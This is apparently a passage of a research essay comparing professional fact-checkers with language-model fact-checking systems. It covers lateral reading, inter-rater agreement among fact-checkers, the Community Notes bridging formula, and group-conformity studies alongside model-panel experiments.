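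Full Fact's *Feedback and corrections* commits the charity to looking at every piece of feedback twice. Someone decides within two weeks whether to act on it, and a senior colleague later reviews all the feedback for mistakes and inconsistencies. If the subject of an article is still unhappy after an internal review, the trustees can appoint an independent person to look at the complaint.

### Leaving the page to check its source

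Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 45 people decide whether to trust live websites: ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 first-year students at Stanford University. They could leave the site and search anywhere, and they thought aloud as they worked.

In one task, participants compared two pages about bullying, one from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members, and one from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of a few hundred that broke away from the Academy over adoption by same-sex couples. In another task, they judged an article on minimumwage.com. A public relations firm for the restaurant and hotel industries runs that site through an institute with a neutral-sounding name.

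| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for judging the College (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Score for judging the Academy (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average seconds before leaving the College's first page | 32 | 88 | 100 |
| Score for judging the wage site, before any hint (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Identified the firm behind the wage site (%) | 100 | 60 | 40 |

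The times exclude two historians and nine students who never left the College's page. Sixty percent of the students thought the College was the more reliable of the two organisations.

The fact-checkers did better because they stopped reading sooner. Wineburg and McGrew call their habit lateral reading because the fact-checkers open new browser tabs beside the original page to see what others say about its owner. One fact-checker spent six seconds on the wage article before looking up who published it. She searched for the institute's name, skipped the first four results and found a page that called it a front group. She confirmed this with a radio story about a reporter who had visited the address and found no sign of the institute. All of this took her a little over two minutes.

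Most historians judged the College by what they found on its own website. Seven of the ten took the College's references, several of which cited genuine journals, as a reason for trust. But a misleading text can contain genuine references, just as it can contain verified quotations.

The study is small, and the researchers chose sites whose appearance was deceptive, which favours people who check the owner first. It also tested judgments about sources, whereas a fact-check must reach a verdict on a claim. Still, the two historians who left the pages quickly did far better than most of their colleagues, which suggests that the habit matters more than the profession. Searching wasn't always enough. One historian used a poorly worded query to look for the wage site's backers, got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating, and gave up.

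### Do fact-checkers agree with one another?

Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, distinguish between differences in which statements organisations check and differences in how they rate them. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, found that only about one statement in ten had been checked by both PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker.

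For the second, Lim used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two organisations would agree on 40 percent of statements by chance and actually agree on 71 percent, κ is 0.31 / 0.60, or 0.52. An early version of Lim's paper reported this value, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), which called it much lower than social scientists accept when two people code the same data. The organisations agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but differed more on statements in between.

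Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, reached a much more favourable conclusion from a larger sample. They used software to compare 11,639 Snopes fact-checks with 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between 2016 and 2022, and found 749 Snopes claims that PolitiFact had also checked. The two gave identical ratings to 521 of them, or 69.6 percent. The researchers then read the other 228 and found one real contradiction.

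Of those 228 differences, 98 came from the rating scales, since Snopes uses labels such as "Miscaptioned" and "Satire" that PolitiFact lacks. Another 59 came from a difference in focus. Both organisations found, for instance, that members of Congress had not given themselves a 21 percent pay rise. Snopes rated the claim "False", while PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" because the budgets for members' offices had gone up. In 57 cases the two had checked slightly different claims. Most of the rest were due to timing.

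The figure of one contradiction in 749 is lenient, because the researchers counted a difference as agreement whenever they could explain it, and they looked for explanations after seeing the ratings. If only the 57 mismatched claims are left out, the two organisations gave identical ratings in 521 of 692 cases, or 75 percent, which seems a fairer estimate of how often they agree. Some of that agreement is still due to chance, since most of the claims that both organisations check are false.

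The organisations also don't work independently. The second step on Holan's checklist is to see whether anyone has already checked the claim, and PolitiFact's staff read the Washington Post, FactCheck.org and members of the IFCN. They are supposed to confirm the sources themselves, but two matching verdicts are still weaker evidence if one team started from the other's article. The same is true of matching votes from two models when one has read the other's answer.

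According to the paper that introduced AVeriTeC, the dataset's annotators agreed on verdicts with a kappa of 0.62. When annotators disagree about a claim, a model's verdict that differs from the official one might still be one that a careful person would defend.

### Requiring agreement across viewpoints

FactCheck.org checked viral posts for Meta from December 2016 to April 2025, when Meta replaced its American fact-checking partners with notes written by users. Meta took the idea from Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers there write short notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. A note becomes public only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

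Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues described the method in *Birdwatch* (2022), named after an early version of the system. The software predicts the rating that person u gives to note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a general average, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is to people in general. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the software infers from the ratings alone. A note normally appears once iₙ reaches about 0.4.

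Suppose 90 raters have fᵤ = +1, ten have fᵤ = −1, and μ + iᵤ is 0.3 for all of them. Both groups give note A an average of 0.9. The 90 give note B an average of 1.0, and the ten give it 0.2. B has a slightly higher plain average than A, 0.92 to 0.90. In the formula, A's ratings don't depend on viewpoint, so its iₙ is 0.6 and the note appears. For B, 0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 1.0 and 0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 0.2, so iₙ is 0.3 and the note stays hidden. The real software also adds penalties that pull these values towards zero.

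The published notes seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines. Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024) examined 205 notes on the subject and judged about 97 percent of them entirely accurate. But the rule kept more than 90 percent of the 1.76 million notes analysed by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (2025) from becoming public. Those that did become public took an average of 14 days in 2025, down from more than 100 in 2022.

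Notes appear too slowly for most viral posts. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated that reposts fell by almost half once a note appeared, but by only about 12 percent over a post's whole life, because much of the sharing had already happened. Community Notes thus gives up speed for accuracy, much as the conformal stopping rule left many questions undecided for the sake of accuracy. The formula for approving notes also doesn't take evidence into account, so a note that repeats a mistake shared by people of all viewpoints can pass.

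### What human groups get wrong and right

In conformity experiments that Solomon Asch published in the 1950s, a student had to say which of three lines matched a fourth after several others, who were working for Asch, had all given the same wrong answer. The 123 students followed the group on 36.8 percent of these trials, although people judging such lines alone are wrong less than 1 percent of the time. About a quarter of the students never followed the group. When one other person in the room gave the right answer, the error rate fell by about three quarters.

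Having an ally also protected GPT-4o, but less than it protected Asch's students. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, copies of GPT-4o that saw only their peers' answers were about 40% less likely to abandon a correct answer if one peer shared it than if none did. The comparison is only an analogy, because Asch's students could see the right answer, while GPT-4o was working on exam questions that its copies had disagreed about. On such questions, the number of peers who disagree is a sensible reason for doubt.

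Stasser and Titus (1985) studied what happens when each member of a group knows something different. Groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best given all the information. When every member had read all the information, 83 percent of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided it among the members, only 18 percent did, although each group still had all the information between them.

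Dividing information among the members of a group can make the best candidate look worse to all of them. Suppose candidate A has eight good points and candidate B has four. If each of four members learns all of B's points but only two of A's, with no overlap between members on A, they all start out preferring B. They could discover the mistake by pooling what they know, but shared facts are more likely to come up. If each member has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they hold, a fact held by one member has a 30 percent chance of coming up, while a fact held by all four has a 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent, chance. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 such studies and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information.

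People in Stasser and Titus's groups often never mentioned the decisive facts, which only some members held. The model panels studied by Wan and colleagues also lost facts that only some members held, but only after every fact had entered the discussion, when the models rewrote their messages. Requiring everyone to list their evidence first could therefore help people more than models, which need a way to keep the list in view afterwards.

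Discussion can also make people much more accurate. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) asked 5,180 people at a live event general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed some of the questions and agreed on an answer. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's first answers.

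Here discussion beat a far larger independent vote, a result rarely seen clearly among language models. This is perhaps partly because the groups never heard one another, so their errors remained partly independent. Four separate panels built from copies of one model would share many more of their errors. The task also matters, because people can combine several rough estimates of a height, but a group choosing between "supported" and "refuted" has no middle answer to move towards.

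### People and models, step by step

People and models differ most clearly in how they get new evidence. In the Norhaven example, a reporter who had never seen the sampling notes could phone the water company and ask how its staff take samples. In most of the experiments with models, the models receive the passages in advance. Even systems that retrieve their own evidence for AVeriTeC can draw on a prepared collection of about 1,000 online sources for each claim, as He and colleagues explain. Scores on that dataset measure how often a model agrees with annotators, and don't show whether it would have found the decisive document by itself.

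Finding the document is not always enough either. One claim in AVeriTeC was that 52 percent of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas. HerO, the system that answers with a single model, refuted it with a 2008 figure of 36 percent, although it had also retrieved a newer source that gave 52 percent. A PolitiFact reporter would have to rate the statement on the information available when the speaker made it, and three editors would have a chance to notice the old date. The organisations' rules don't show how often editors catch such errors.

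Human fact-checkers don't always form their first judgments independently either. PolitiFact's editors know the reporter's recommended rating before they vote, and in the Obama case they had discussed it for hours. Some model panels work in a similar way, with one model drafting an answer and the others responding. Kaesberg and colleagues slightly improved such panels' results on one task by having every model draft an answer first. Editors could also write down a rating before hearing the recommendation, though nothing here tests whether that would improve their verdicts. Independence is easier to arrange with models, because a designer can leave the other answers out of the prompt, while an editor can't forget a colleague's opinion after hearing it.

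Human fact-checkers' accountability is harder to reproduce with language models. An IFCN member publishes its sources, names its funders and submits to outside assessment, and readers can complain to the network if they think it has broken the code. The fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) expected automated systems to meet a similar standard. They wanted explanations that mirror a human fact-checker's process, let them repeat and verify each step, and show what remains uncertain or missing. They liked short explanations as long as these kept the details needed for checking.

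A model's explanation can fail this test even when it reads well. Batra and colleagues found that models often had their new answer before they wrote any reasons for it. Human journalists may do the same. Adair describes colleagues going back and forth between two ratings, which suggests that they sometimes write the justification after a close call. But they publish their sources, so an outsider can still reach a different conclusion. A convincing but wrong explanation can also do harm. Pavlíček and colleagues cite research in which readers who saw one did worse than readers who saw no explanation, and in which retrieved passages were the safer aid. They also cite a study in which fact-checks written by a language model did not make readers better at judging headlines.

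Human fact-checkers can correct a verdict after publishing it, but the experiments with models end when the system gives its verdict. Adding rounds of discussion is a poor substitute, because the same models reread the same material, while a reader may bring a document that the fact-checkers did not have. But complaints from readers also create social pressure. PolitiFact changed the Obama rating after hearing from many readers, and outsiders cannot tell how much it was swayed by better arguments and how much by the number of complaints. Full Fact recognises this danger and says that its feedback process must not let anyone push its work in one direction. Researchers could test models for the same problem by comparing how they respond to one well-supported objection and to many objections that give no reasons.

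Human fact-checkers are much slower than language models. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How does PolitiFact Georgia's Truth-O-Meter work?*, researching one claim can take from hours to a few days or longer. By Holan's count, PolitiFact published more than 18,000 fact-checks between 2007 and 2022, or about three a day. The vote of five that Pavlíček and colleagues tested used about 19,000 tokens per claim, so a system of that kind could process thousands of claims a day. But it is faster partly because nobody contacts the speaker or interviews an expert, and because the evidence in that experiment was ready in advance.

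Fact-checkers already use this speed for tasks where an error does little harm. According to Full Fact's *Frequently asked questions*, its AI tools monitor news, radio, television and social media for new claims and repeats of old ones, and support its fact-checkers without replacing them. Some interviewees in *Show Me the Work* hoped that AI would reduce their workload, though many doubted automated fact-checking. The study also warns that language models may widen existing gaps between organisations with different languages and budgets.

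Few studies compare people and models directly, and those that do cover only parts of the fact-checking process. Carro and colleagues had both judge the same kind of debates. Discussion afterwards barely changed people's accuracy, but it lowered the accuracy of panels whose members were all the same model with assigned beliefs. Wineburg and McGrew tested only people, and the AVeriTeC experiments tested only models. A fair comparison of the whole process would give professional fact-checkers and a model system the same new claims before anyone had published a verdict on them. Reviewers would then judge the results without knowing who produced them.
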